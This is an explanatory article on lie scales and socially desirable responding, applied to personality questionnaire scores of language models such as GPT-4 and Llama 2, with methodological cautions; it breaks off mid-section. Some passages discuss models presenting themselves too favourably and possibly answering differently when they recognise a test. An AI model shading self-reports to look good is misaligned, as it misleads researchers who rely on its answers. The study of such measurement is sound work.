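# Socially desirable responding in language models: how to interpret a high lie-scale score and the label "hypocritical"

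## What a lie scale is, how it is scored and what it measures in people

Socially desirable responding means giving answers that look good rather than answers that are accurate. Psychologists try to detect it with a lie scale (L scale), a set of questionnaire items that adds a point each time the respondent claims an unusual virtue or denies a common fault. Chatbots deny ordinary faults so consistently that they score far above most people, and a psychologist who interpreted their scores by the rules used for people would suspect them of lying. But when a chatbot denies ever having been late for work, the denial is true, because the chatbot has never had a job.

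A chatbot is built on a language model, a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train the model on a very large amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The pretrained model can continue a text in almost any voice, honest or dishonest. Developers then add alignment training, which is meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), this stage usually combines training on instructions that people have defined with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the kind that people prefer. Malberg and colleagues think it likely that human biases enter models through this whole procedure.

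Alignment training also teaches the model to answer as one particular character, the assistant persona, which is typically polite, careful and eager to help. When a questionnaire item contains the word "you", the model normally answers as that character.

### The Eysenck lie scale and its key

In *Who Is ChatGPT?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave five language models thirteen psychological questionnaires. One was the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire (Revised), or EPQ-R, which Sybil Eysenck, Hans Eysenck and Paul Barrett published in 1985. Of its 100 yes/no questions, 23 concern extraversion (being sociable and lively), 24 neuroticism (being prone to worry and low moods) and 32 psychoticism (being tough-minded and lacking empathy, not being mentally ill). The other 21 form the lie scale and are scattered unmarked among the rest.

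The lie scale predates the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. The Eysencks' first inventory covered only neuroticism and extraversion, and its 1964 successor added a lie scale, according to the reference entry *Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*. The 1985 revision of the questionnaire rebuilt the psychoticism scale but kept the previous edition's 21 lie items unchanged.

An item's keying is the answer that scores a point. *Adaptación y estudio psicométrico del EPQ-R* (Aguilar, Tous and Andrés Pueyo, 1990), a study of the Spanish version, gives the full key. A "yes" scores on six items (15, 23, 39, 62, 86 and 98), which describe rare virtues, such as keeping every promise however inconvenient, or having obeyed at once and without grumbling as a child. A "no" scores on fifteen items (4, 10, 19, 27, 32, 44, 49, 53, 57, 66, 71, 77, 82, 89 and 93), which describe common faults, such as taking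 credit for someone else's work, blaming another person for one's own mistake, and putting off until tomorrow what ought to be done today.

The example below uses six items to show how a lie scale is scored. The wording follows Carepatron's *Self-report Inventory*, a copy of the English questionnaire, and the respondent is invented.

| Item | Question | Answer that scores | Respondent's answer | Points |
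|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Are all your habits good and desirable? | Yes | No | 0 |
| 62 | Do you always wash before a meal? | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 86 | Do you always practice what you preach? | Yes | No | 0 |
| 49 | Do you sometimes boast a little? | No | Yes | 0 |
| 66 | Have you ever cheated at a game? | No | No | 1 |
| 89 | Have you ever been late for an appointment or work? | No | Yes | 0 |

This person scores 2 out of 6. That is no reason for suspicion, because some people do always wash before a meal and some have never cheated at a game. Scores on the full scale range from 0 to 21.

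A raw score means little without a norm, which is the mean and standard deviation of scores in a reference group. Aguilar and colleagues tested 201 men and 665 women studying psychology in Barcelona. The men averaged 9.12 points (standard deviation 3.78) and the women 10.41 (standard deviation 3.43). The top tenth of scores began at about 14 points for the men and 15 for the women.

Because the key is unbalanced, a respondent who answers "no" to every question without reading any of them scores 15 points. That is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean for the Barcelona men and 1.3 above the mean for the women. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say, moves scores towards 6. Someone who tosses a coin for each answer will score 10.5 on average, almost exactly the mean for the female students, so an ordinary score does not show that the respondent read the questions.

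Researchers also use shorter forms with twelve or six lie items. *The Personality Trap* (2026), a study of the personas that language models generate, uses the six-item form. A score of five is close to the maximum on that form but well below average on the full scale, so readers need to know the number of items to interpret a score.

### From a denial to a suspicion

No answer on the scale proves that a person lied. We can only estimate how likely a lie is, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 95% of people have at some time taken something that was not theirs, that 10% of those people deny it, and that everyone who has never taken anything truthfully says so. Among 1,000 respondents, 95 of the 950 who have taken something would deny it falsely, and the other 50 would deny it truthfully. About 66% of the 145 denials would therefore be false.

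Write *c* for the share of people who have the fault and *d* for the share of those people who deny it. Then

share of denials that are false = *cd* / (*cd* + 1 − *c*).

The share of denials that are false depends heavily on both quantities. If only 70% of people have the fault and *d* stays at 10%, the share drops to 19%. If 95% have the fault but only 2% of them deny it, the share is 28%. Such an item is informative only where the fault is close to universal and a fair number of people conceal it.

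Adding up 21 items is supposed to compensate for the weakness of each one, which is that a virtuous answer may be true. A few people have never taken even a pin that belonged to someone else, but hardly anyone has also never boasted, been late or said something nasty about another person. If 5% of people were free of each fault and the faults were unrelated, only one person in 8,000 would be free of any given three. But faults are related. Someone who is scrupulous about other people's property is probably scrupulous about card games too, so a run of virtuous answers is less improbable than this calculation suggests.

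Real scores are also much higher than the invented figures imply. If every item were like the example, the average respondent would score about 3 points (21 × 0.145), but the Barcelona students averaged 9 to 10. A French study, *Are attitudes toward peace and war the two sides of the same coin*, used the six-item form and describes the answers that earn a point as desirable but highly unlikely. The mean score was 3.38 out of 6, so the average participant gave more than half of these answers.

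Two different populations could produce such a result. Suppose a typical score is 10 out of 21, so that on average 48% of respondents give the answer that scores a point. In one population, 95% of people have the fault in question and 45% of those deny it, so about 90% of the denials are false. In the other, only 52% have the fault and all of them admit it, so none of the denials is false. The answers alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the average score depends on both how many people have the fault and how many of those deny it. Respondents may also be honest but read the questions loosely, taking "always" to mean "as a rule" and not counting the pin. A researcher needs evidence from outside the questionnaire to choose among these explanations.

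The invented 95% is also a figure for people, and it applies only to respondents who have had a childhood, possessions within reach and appointments to keep.

### Other scales and the two kinds of distortion

The Eysenck scale was modelled on the L scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long clinical questionnaire that Starke Hathaway and J. C. McKinley first published in the 1940s. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023), which gave the MMPI to GPT-3.5, describes the L scale as a measure of "faking good rather than owning up to human weaknesses". The MMPI also has separate scales for inconsistent answers, for the habit of answering "true" to everything, and for how far the answers depart from those of the general population. A clinician can consult these before concluding that a patient is faking. The lie scale is the only check of this kind in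 the EPQ-R, so anyone who wants the others must add them.

Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published the most popular of the later scales in 1960. Allen Edwards had drawn the items for an earlier scale from the MMPI, where many questions concern symptoms of illness, so a respondent could score low because of illness rather than frankness. Crowne and Marlowe wrote 33 true/false items about conduct that everyone approves of but few people achieve, and referred to illness as little as they could. They took a high score to reflect a need for approval, which is a milder interpretation than lying because a person may seek approval by behaving well.

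Delroy Paulhus then divided socially desirable responding into two components. In impression management, respondents knowingly describe themselves too favourably to influence an audience. Self-deceptive enhancement is an over-favourable self-description that the respondent believes. Paulhus's 40-item questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, gives a score for each component. In 2002 he split both again, according to whether people exaggerate their competence or play down their faults.

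Only impression management is close to lying in the everyday sense. Someone who sincerely thinks all his habits are good is mistaken about himself, but he is not deceiving the psychologist. *Are social desirability scales desirable?* (Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott, 2021) reviews how the older scales relate to the two components. The MMPI lie scale is mostly associated with impression management, the Edwards scale with self-deceptive enhancement, and the Marlowe-Crowne scale partly with both. The Eysenck scale gives a single total that does not separate the two. Its content resembles impression management (item 27, on taking other people's things, closely resembles an item in Paulhus's impression-management set), but the total cannot show whether respondents believed their answers. In a paper summarised in *Correlation between the Need for Cognitive Closure and Narrative Creativity*, the Eysencks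 suggested that some high scores come from a lack of insight rather than a propensity to lie.

### Distortion or real virtue

Psychologists have argued for decades over what a high score means in people. Lanz and colleagues call the two positions style and substance. On the style view, the score measures a distorted way of answering that makes respondents look better than they are. On the substance view, it measures something true about the person, such as conformity, self-control or good conduct. A researcher who holds the style view would therefore trust a high scorer's other answers less, while one who holds the substance view would trust them more.

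The style view is the original one. Helmes (1980), in *A Psychometric Investigation of the Eysenck Personality Questionnaire*, reports that the Eysencks took a high score as a sign of a tendency to "fake good". He gave the 1975 edition and a separate measure of desirability to 191 Canadian students, and those with higher lie scores also tended to score higher on desirability. A factor analysis, which sorts items into groups that people tend to answer alike, produced one large group in which 11 of the 21 main items came from the lie scale. The group covered greed, slander, cheating and irritability, and Helmes called it primarily a social desirability component. These results give the style view only limited support because, as Helmes observes, a correlation between a scale and desirability mainly reflects how desirable the trait is. Honest people who do not cheat would produce the same correlation.

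Some researchers have gone further and treated every point as a falsehood. In *Speech Spectrum's Correlation with Speakers' Eysenck Personality Traits*, Chinese participants spoke their answers into a microphone, and the researchers counted each reply that scored on the lie scale as a lie. They then analysed the sound spectra of these replies, 141 "lying" yeses and 334 "lying" noes. Nobody checked whether any of the answers was false. Even on the invented figures above, which favour the style view, about a third of the denials would be true.

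The substance view gained ground in 1983, when Robert McCrae and Paul Costa compared people's descriptions of themselves with descriptions by their husbands and wives. If high scorers were inflating their self-descriptions, correcting for the score should have brought the two descriptions closer together. It did not, and more often it reduced the agreement. McCrae and Costa concluded that the scales contained more substance than style. In 1996 Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Angelika Reiss pooled studies from personnel selection, where applicants have a strong reason to make themselves look good. They found that desirability scores correlated with emotional stability and conscientiousness, and that correcting for the scores barely changed how well personality tests predicted job performance. Liad Uziel argued in 2010 that impression management scales largely identify people with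 good self-control in social situations. On that account, high scorers behave well around others and report it accurately.

Aguilar and colleagues similarly concluded that the Eysenck lie scale itself measures real aspects of personality more than a tendency in answering. In their factor analysis, the lie items did not all group together. Most of the items where denying a fault raises the score grouped with the psychoticism items, so students who described themselves as hostile or unfeeling also admitted to cheating and taking advantage of people. Claims of virtue, such as keeping promises and washing before meals, grouped with caution and respect for rules, in a factor the study labels social rigidity. The sample was young, mostly female and drawn entirely from psychology courses, and all the evidence was self-report. Still, the split between the two kinds of item means that two respondents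 with the same total may have reached it in quite different ways.

Self-reports cannot settle whether self-reports should be believed, so later researchers looked for other evidence. In a 2016 meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies, Brian Connelly and Luye Chang compared people's self-ratings on Paulhus's inventory with ratings by acquaintances. They found that scores reflected both real traits (substance) and a tendency to describe oneself favorably (style), but more substance than style. Lanz and colleagues object that acquaintances are usually friends, who may flatter the person for reasons of their own. Ingo Zettler and colleagues studied behavior instead. In experiments that gave participants a chance to cheat, those with high impression-management scores cheated less, which counts against calling the measure a lie scale.

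One experiment found signs of both overclaiming and honesty in people with high impression-management scores. In a 2019 study by Müller and Moshagen, described by Lanz and colleagues, 460 participants divided a sum of money between themselves and another person, once hypothetically and once for real. High scorers showed a larger gap between what they said they would give and what they gave, which looks like ordinary overclaiming. They also cheated less than other people in a cheating task.

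Lanz and colleagues carried out the largest test of desirability scales against behaviour. They gathered 41 independent samples with 8,980 adults, all of whom had filled in a desirability scale and played at least one of six economic games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the trust game, the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the commons dilemma. In the dictator game, for instance, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another. In all six games, players can benefit others at some cost to themselves. Such generosity is socially desirable, and several desirability items ask about it more or less directly. Lanz and colleagues reasoned that high scorers should be less generous than low scorers if the scales measured distortion, and more generous if they measured virtue.

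Neither happened. The average correlation between score and generosity, corrected for the unreliability of the scales, was 0.04 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.07), so the score accounts for less than 0.2% of the differences in generosity. In the six samples (2,429 people) where the data allowed the two components to be separated, the correlations were also weak, at 0.07 for impression management and 0.03 for self-deceptive enhancement.

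The circumstances of the games mattered only slightly:

| Condition | Samples | Participants | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical money | 9 | 2,620 | 0.07 |
| Real money | 29 | 5,784 | 0.02 |
| Online | 14 | 3,314 | 0.02 |
| Offline | 24 | 5,149 | 0.04 |

The difference between hypothetical and real money was statistically significant and points towards style, since being generous with hypothetical money costs nothing. The style view also predicts a weaker link among online players, who are more anonymous and have less reason to impress anyone, but the difference between online and offline was not significant. The choice of scale made no clear difference either. Lanz and colleagues conclude that the scales measure some unknown mixture of style and substance, and advise researchers to stop using them.

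Lanz and colleagues make a stronger case against the substance view than against the style view. A scale that measured only distortion would correlate negatively with generosity if people who exaggerate their virtues were meaner than average. If kind and selfish people exaggerate equally, the correlation would be zero, which is close to the observed 0.04. The result counts heavily against the idea that a high score identifies generous people, though a decision or two over small sums is a rough measure of character. There is little evidence on the Eysenck scale in particular, since Lanz and colleagues list only one of the 41 samples as having used it.

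What a lie scale measures may also depend on the situation. After four experiments with varied instructions, the Eysencks and Shaw concluded that the more motive people have to dissemble, the more negative the correlation between lie scores and neuroticism is. A person trying to look good denies both faults and worries, which raises the lie score and lowers the neuroticism score. Where nobody has much to gain, the two should be nearly unrelated, and the lie scale is then more likely to reflect real differences in conformity. In the Barcelona sample, where the students had nothing obvious to gain, the correlation was only −0.13. This correlational test needs a group of respondents whose scores vary, and it can't show whether any one of them is dissembling.

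Careful users now draw only limited conclusions from the score. *A Comparative Study of Early Maladaptive Schema Profiles*, which compares people convicted of homicide with people from the community, uses the EPQ-R lie score only in a secondary analysis, to check whether the main results hold after adjusting for it. The study treats a high score as a sign of favourable self-presentation and states that adjusting for the score does not fully correct for bias in self-reports.

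## The scores chatbots have received and where the label "hypocritical" comes from

In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 18.0 out of 21 on the Eysenck lie scale, while the men in the comparison group averaged 7.1. GPT-4's score comes from PsychoBench, a set of thirteen questionnaires that Huang and colleagues gave to five language models. They also introduced the label "hypocritical" for chatbots in that study. Studies of other models and scales have since found scores from ordinary human levels to almost the maximum.

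### The PsychoBench scores

Three of the five models were successive OpenAI releases: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) and GPT-4. The other two were chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 13 billion.

Huang and colleagues told each model that it was a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers, explained what each number meant, and listed the statements to score one by one. On the yes/no EPQ-R, the only possible answers were 0 and 1. They restricted replies to numbers to make the answers easy to process and to stop models from declining questions about personal opinions and experiences. The format also prevented a model from replying that a question about being late for work did not apply because it had never had a job.

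Each model answered each questionnaire ten times, and the researchers shuffled the items to limit the influence of their order. They set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero for the OpenAI models and to 0.01 for Llama 2. For comparison, they used the norms published with the EPQ-R in 1985, which come from 408 men and 494 women aged 17 to 70, mainly students and teachers.

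| Respondent | Mean lie score | Standard deviation | Distance above men (human SDs) | Distance above women (human SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 13.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 17.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Men | 7.1 | 4.3 | | |
| Women | 6.9 | 4.0 | | |

The last two columns show how far each score is from the human mean, in human standard deviations. For GPT-4 compared with men, this is (18.0 − 7.1) / 4.3 = 2.5. If men's scores followed a normal distribution, fewer than one man in a hundred would score as high as GPT-4, about one in sixteen would score as high as Llama 2 7B, and more than one in four would score as high as GPT-3.5. Huang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the models consistently score high.

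These distances depend on which norm is used. The Barcelona psychology students scored well above the 1985 group. Compared with the students, GPT-4 is still more than two standard deviations above the average for either sex, but GPT-3.5 falls between the men's and women's averages, and the Llama 2 models score close to the cutoff for the top tenth of male students.

### Ten runs of one model are not ten respondents

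In the table, the standard deviation for people measures how much individuals differ from one another (4.3 among the 408 men), while the standard deviation for a model measures how much its answers vary from run to run (1.4 for Llama 2 7B). With the temperature near zero, most of Llama 2 7B's variation probably comes from the order of the items. Ten thousand runs would give a more precise average for that model but would not show how chatbots differ from one another.

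Dividing by a model's own standard deviation instead of the human one makes differences look misleadingly large. text-davinci-003 scores 2.5 human standard deviations above the men's average, but 6.3 of the model's own standard deviations above it. In O'Malley's (2026) study of four OpenAI models, *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, one model's anxiety score changed by 8.15 points between two ways of presenting the questions. The effect size is 8.6 using the spread between runs and 2.4 using the spread in the general population. O'Malley reported both figures but declined to run significance tests against human norms, because 100 trials of a single model are not a sample from a comparable population. Huang and colleagues did run such tests, but a significant result in their study means only that one model's average under one prompt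 differs from the human average.

GPT-4's own spread of 4.4 is surprisingly large. For any set of scores, the variance cannot exceed

(highest − mean) × (mean − lowest).

The variance of a set of scores can't exceed the distance from the mean to the highest score multiplied by the distance from the mean to the lowest. No run can score above 21, so GPT-4's highest run is at most 3 points above its mean. The variance of its ten runs is at least 17.4, so the lowest run must be at least 5.8 points below the mean, at 12 or less. The same reasoning applied to GPT-4's psychoticism score (mean 3.0, standard deviation 5.3) shows that at least one run scored above 11 on that scale. One or two odd runs may account for much of the spread, but the published averages aren't enough to confirm this.

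Huang and colleagues also say GPT-4 has the most pronounced tendency towards lying. Its average score is only 0.2 points higher than text-davinci-003's, and the standard error of GPT-4's average alone is about 1.4, so the two are effectively tied.

### The passage that contains the label

Huang and colleagues use the word "hypocritical" when discussing whether models have more negative traits than people. They describe the lie items as "unethical yet commonplace behaviors encountered in daily life". They reason that models abstain from these behaviours because they have positive tendencies, "giving rise to what might be termed a 'hypocritical' disposition".

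Their example of such an item, "Are all your habits good and desirable ones?", is one of the six that claim a virtue. Only the other fifteen, which are about faults, describe unethical behaviour. PsychoBench reports only total scores, but the two highest still indicate which kinds of answer produced them. Denying faults can contribute at most 15 points, so GPT-4 must also have claimed at least three of the six virtues in an average run. The Llama 2 models could have reached their scores by denials alone.

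The explanation also fits the label badly. A respondent who abstains from bad conduct and says so is answering accurately. Hypocrisy requires conduct that contradicts the self-description, and the questionnaire recorded no conduct. Huang and colleagues hedged "hypocritical" with "might be termed" and quotation marks, but such hedges are easily lost when other people repeat the label.

### Lie scores beside dark traits

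People who want to make a good impression would probably also deny being vain, manipulative or callous. PsychoBench makes it possible to check this because it includes the Dark Triad Dirty Dozen, twelve statements that respondents rate from 1 to 9. Four statements concern narcissism (an inflated sense of self-importance), four Machiavellianism (manipulating others and disregarding morality) and four psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). The human norm comes from 470 psychology undergraduates in the United States.

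| Respondent | Lie score | Narcissism | Machiavellianism | Psychopathy | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 17.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.7 | 6.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Human norm | 7.1 (men), 6.9 (women) | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

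GPT-4 had the highest lie-scale score and the lowest scores on dark traits, two of them close to the minimum of 1. It also scored 39.9 out of 40 on confidence in its own abilities and 6.8 out of 7 on empathy. A person with these scores would be either exceptionally good or trying hard to seem so.

Llama 2 7B is harder to describe as a faker. Its lie score is 1.5 standard deviations above the men's, but its psychopathy score is more than one standard deviation above the students' and its narcissism score is 0.9 above. On the EPQ-R, it scored 9.6 for psychoticism, where men average 7.2. Someone who denies small faults to impress the reader would probably hide these traits too. However, the model's answers may not indicate these traits, because its average of 5.0 is the midpoint of the rating scale, and a model that answered without much regard to the content would get the same average.

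Ranking the five models by lie score gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by average dark-trait score. A random ordering would produce this once in 120 times, but the models are not independent, since three come from one company and two from one family, so the pattern is only suggestive. It resembles the Barcelona study's finding that students who admitted faults also described themselves as hostile or unfeeling. Weakening the effect of GPT-4's safety training raised its dark-trait scores to about the students' level but barely changed its lie score (17.5).

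Neuroticism scores do not follow the same pattern. Denying one's worries is part of making a good impression, and GPT-4 admitted few, scoring 3.9 out of 24 against 10.5 for men. But text-davinci-003, whose lie score was almost the same as GPT-4's, scored 16.4, and GPT-3.5 scored 21.8. On the Big Five Inventory, another personality questionnaire in PsychoBench, GPT-3.5 scored as less neurotic than people (2.3 against 3.3 on a five-point scale). Because two questionnaires for the same trait gave opposite results for one model, it would be unwise to treat any single PsychoBench score as a settled fact about a model's character.

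### GPT-3.5 as a liar and as a hero

Huang and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 to answer as four different characters:

| Role | Lie score |
|---|---|
| Psychopath | 1.5 |
| Liar | 2.5 |
| Helpful assistant (default) | 9.6 |
| Ordinary person | 13.2 |
| Hero | 17.6 |

When GPT-3.5 played a liar, it scored far below the human average on the lie scale. Huang and colleagues explain that it treated the items as descriptions of bad behaviour, which a bad character admits to. In the same role, it also had notably low accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test on which a model has to avoid popular falsehoods. The role in which it was least truthful about the world therefore earned one of the lowest lie scores, so reading the lie score as a measure of how much the model lies would get this comparison backwards.

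GPT-3.5 scored 13.2 on the lie scale in the ordinary-person role, which is 1.4 standard deviations above the men's average and much further from it than the default assistant's 9.6. Its answers described someone with unusually few faults. Huang and colleagues write that the role brought the model's results close to the human averages, but this is not true of the lie scale.

### Seven models on an impression-management scale

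Later work with a different scale found fewer extreme scores. Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2024), in *Personality testing of large language models*, gave seven models several personality questionnaires twice, five days apart. One was the Bidimensional Impression Management Index, which has 20 statements rated from 1 to 7. Half measure agentic management, or exaggerating one's competence, status and cleverness. The other half measure communal management, or stressing one's cooperativeness and playing down misconduct. The communal half more closely resembles the Eysenck lie scale, which has hardly any questions about talent.

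The table gives each model's average and, in brackets, its distance from the human norm in human standard deviations. The norm comes from people who were told to answer honestly. "Unstable" means a model's two sets of answers agreed too poorly to justify a comparison.

| Respondent | Agentic management | Communal management |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.25 (−0.2) | 4.00 (+0.5) |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.05 (+0.7) | 3.60 (unstable) |
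| GPT-4 | 3.75 (+0.4) | 3.80 (+0.3) |
| GPT-4o | 4.45 (+1.2) | 4.40 (+0.8) |
| Gemini | 3.00 (−0.5) | 3.25 (unstable) |
| Llama 3 | 4.60 (+1.4) | 5.25 (+1.7) |
| Mixtral | 3.70 (+0.3) | 4.10 (unstable) |
| Human norm | 3.41 | 3.50 |

Bodroža and colleagues counted a score as different from the human norm if it was more than one standard deviation away. Llama 3 passed that threshold on both halves. GPT-4o passed it only on the agentic half, so it overrated its abilities but did not deny misconduct to an unusual degree. The other five models stayed within the normal range wherever their answers were stable enough to compare.

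GPT-4's result is the most surprising, because it was 2.5 standard deviations above the average for men in PsychoBench and only 0.3 above the norm here. Several differences between the studies could be responsible. Bodroža and colleagues told the models to pretend to be human, and added "just for the sake of the game" if a model hesitated. A model speaking as a human can admit to having been late, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since playing an ordinary person raised GPT-3.5's score in PsychoBench. Their seven-point scale also allowed mild answers, whereas the EPQ-R requires a yes or no. The two studies used different statements and probably different versions of GPT-4.

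Most models also rated themselves as kinder, more conscientious or less manipulative than people rate themselves. Because the communal scores were mostly average, Bodroža and colleagues suggest that these favourable self-descriptions could be considered true, but the evidence is too weak to support this. An average impression-management score removes one reason to suspect distortion, but it does not confirm the other answers. The communal score was also too unstable to use for three of the seven models.

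### The six-item lie scale in six languages

GPT-4o again scored high on the six lie items in the short form of the Eysenck questionnaire (EPQR-A). In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) gave it the questionnaire 100 times in each of six languages. They then had it invent 826 students at Spanish universities, matched in age and sex to a real sample of 655 women and 171 men, and answer as each student.

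The Spanish version needs care, because its lie scale gives points in the opposite direction, so that a *low* score means favourable self-presentation. Ferreira and colleagues report 2.03 for GPT-4o in Spanish and around 5 in every other language. A reader who missed the reversal would conclude that the model is much franker in Spanish. Subtracting the Spanish scores from six puts them on the usual scale:

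| Language | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o as 826 students |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.80 | 5.89 |
| Slovak | 5.44 | 5.83 |
| Portuguese | 5.54 | 5.96 |
| Hebrew | 5.22 | 5.90 |
| Turkish | 5.54 | 5.90 |
| Spanish (converted) | 3.97 | 5.39 |

The real Spanish students averaged 2.71 after the same conversion, with a standard deviation of 1.61. In Spanish, GPT-4o on its own scored 0.8 standard deviations above them, and its simulated students scored 1.7 above. In preliminary tests in Spanish, GPT-3.5 was 0.7 above the real students and GPT-4 was 1.4 above, the same order as in PsychoBench. More randomness lowered the scores a little. When Ferreira and colleagues raised the temperature from 0 to 1.5, GPT-3.5's converted score fell from 4.57 to 3.65, closer to the 3 expected from answering by coin toss.

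The simulated students are more revealing because an invented nineteen-year-old, unlike a chatbot, has had a childhood and has lectures to attend. GPT-4o still answered for almost all of them as if they had never done anything wrong. The real students' scores varied a good deal, and women scored higher than men (2.85 against 2.16). Among the simulated students who answered in Spanish, the difference between the sexes was not statistically significant.

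When nearly everyone gets the maximum score, a scale has few differences to measure. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items vary together, was between 0.06 and 0.47 for the simulated students' lie scores in every language except English (0.74). Researchers usually want at least 0.70. A lie scale therefore cannot identify the less candid members of a simulated population like this one.

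### Personas that inherit a high score

Five more sets of near-maximum scores come from *The Personality Trap*, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers gave five models the English answers of the 826 simulated students. Each model generated a persona to fit each set of answers and then completed the questionnaire as that persona. The average lie scores were 5.94 for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.93 for GPT-3.5, 5.92 for GPT-4o, 5.90 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.22 for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

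The personas largely inherited their scores from the answers that the models started from, which already averaged 5.89, so the similar scores don't show that models from three companies independently agree. One description includes the phrase "always practicing what they preach", which is almost word for word one of the lie items. The experiment shows that these models preserve a nearly perfect score when they are given one, but it doesn't show what they would score otherwise.

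The same caution applies to the strangest profile in the study. In one condition, the researchers changed only the psychoticism answers, setting them to give the highest possible score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's personas then averaged 5.51 out of 6 for psychoticism and 5.42 for lying, a profile of callous, rebellious people who almost never admit to a small misdeed. Judging by the Barcelona data, few real people combine the two. The contradiction was already in the input the researchers gave the models.

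### The age of the scores

Developers had released all of these models by the end of 2024, so even the studies published in 2026 describe earlier generations. For example, O'Malley's study, published in November 2026, tested four OpenAI models from 2024. It did not use a lie scale. The models answered four health questionnaires, either one question at a time or with all the questions together. In 14 of 16 comparisons, their answers indicated fewer symptoms, less drinking or healthier habits when the questions were presented together. PsychoBench also presented its items together, so its lie scores may come from the more flattering of the two arrangements. O'Malley warns that the design cannot show whether the answers changed because the models recognized a test or because the longer prompt affected them in some other way.

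The old scores do not form a trend that could be extended to a 2026 model. OpenAI's three successive models in PsychoBench scored 17.8, 9.6 and 18.0.

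## Giving the test to a model and ruling out false readings

The instructions, the permitted answers and the scoring key can each change a model's lie score. A model that gives the same answer to every question can appear unusually frank on one scale and unusually virtuous on another.

### Setting up the test

The researcher first chooses a scale, which comes with a scoring key and a norm. Well-known scales have been in print for decades, so their items may be in the model's training data. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls this data contamination and warns that a model may reproduce memorised patterns. Rewording the items reduces the risk, but the published norm comes from people who answered the original wording, so it may no longer apply.

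Next, the researcher decides whether the model should answer as itself or as a human character. A chatbot answering literally as itself can truthfully deny most of the fifteen faults on the Eysenck scale but can claim few of the virtues, such as washing before meals. Its total could therefore come close to 15 even if it isn't trying to look good. A human character has a past that the questions apply to, but that past is invented, so there are no facts for the model to misreport. The score then describes the kind of person the model portrays. The results of PsychoBench and of Bodroža and colleagues do not show clearly whether playing a human character raises or lowers the score.

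Whether to allow the answer "does not apply" can matter more than either of these choices. Suppose a model denies all fifteen faults and claims three virtues, for 18 points, and eight of the denials concern things only a person can do. If the model instead answers "does not apply" to those eight, the researcher has to decide how to score those answers. Giving them no points lowers the score to 10, and giving them half a point each lowers it to 14. Leaving them out and scaling the score on the other 13 items up to 21 items gives 16.2. Compared with the men in the 1985 norm, the model is 2.5 standard deviations above average with a forced yes or no, but only 0.7 above if the eight answers get no points. PsychoBench's number-only prompt forced an answer, which favours a high score.

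The items should then go to the model in a new random order for each run, so that no item always follows the same neighbour. Order alone may matter little. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (Huang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023), a companion study by members of the PsychoBench team, gave GPT-3.5 a Big Five questionnaire in the original order, in one fixed shuffled order and in a hundred random orders, and found no significant differences. But presenting the items together rather than separately does matter, as O'Malley's health questionnaires showed. When the items share a conversation, each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next, and an early denial may make later denials more likely.

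Repeated runs at a temperature of zero are useful only if something changes between them, so the researcher should also vary the wording of the instructions and the order of the answer options.

Finally, the researcher should count refusals and report them separately from the score. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) lists refusal rates for four personality tests beside measures of sensitivity to prompt, option order and paraphrase. Other studies have converted refusals into answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) recorded every unusable reply as a 3 on a five-point scale, which makes a model that declines to answer look moderate. On a lie scale, a refusal that earns no point looks the same as admitting a fault. Models probably also refuse awkward items more often, so the items they do answer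 don't represent the whole scale.

### Always "yes" and always "no"

A model may lean towards one answer whatever the question. The Eysenck key gives a point for "yes" on six items and for "no" on fifteen. All 15 items on the L scale of the MMPI-2, the 1989 revision of the MMPI, score a point for "false", because each states an everyday weakness that a frank person would admit to.

| Way of answering | Eysenck lie scale (0 to 21) | Distance from 1985 men (human SDs) | MMPI-2 L scale (0 to 15) |
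|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "true" to everything | 6 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 10.5 | +0.8 | 7.5 |
| "No" or "false" to everything | 15 | +1.8 | 15 |

If a model says "yes" to a share *p* of the items regardless of content, its expected scores are

Eysenck lie score = 6*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 − 9*p*

MMPI-2 L score = 15(1 − *p*).

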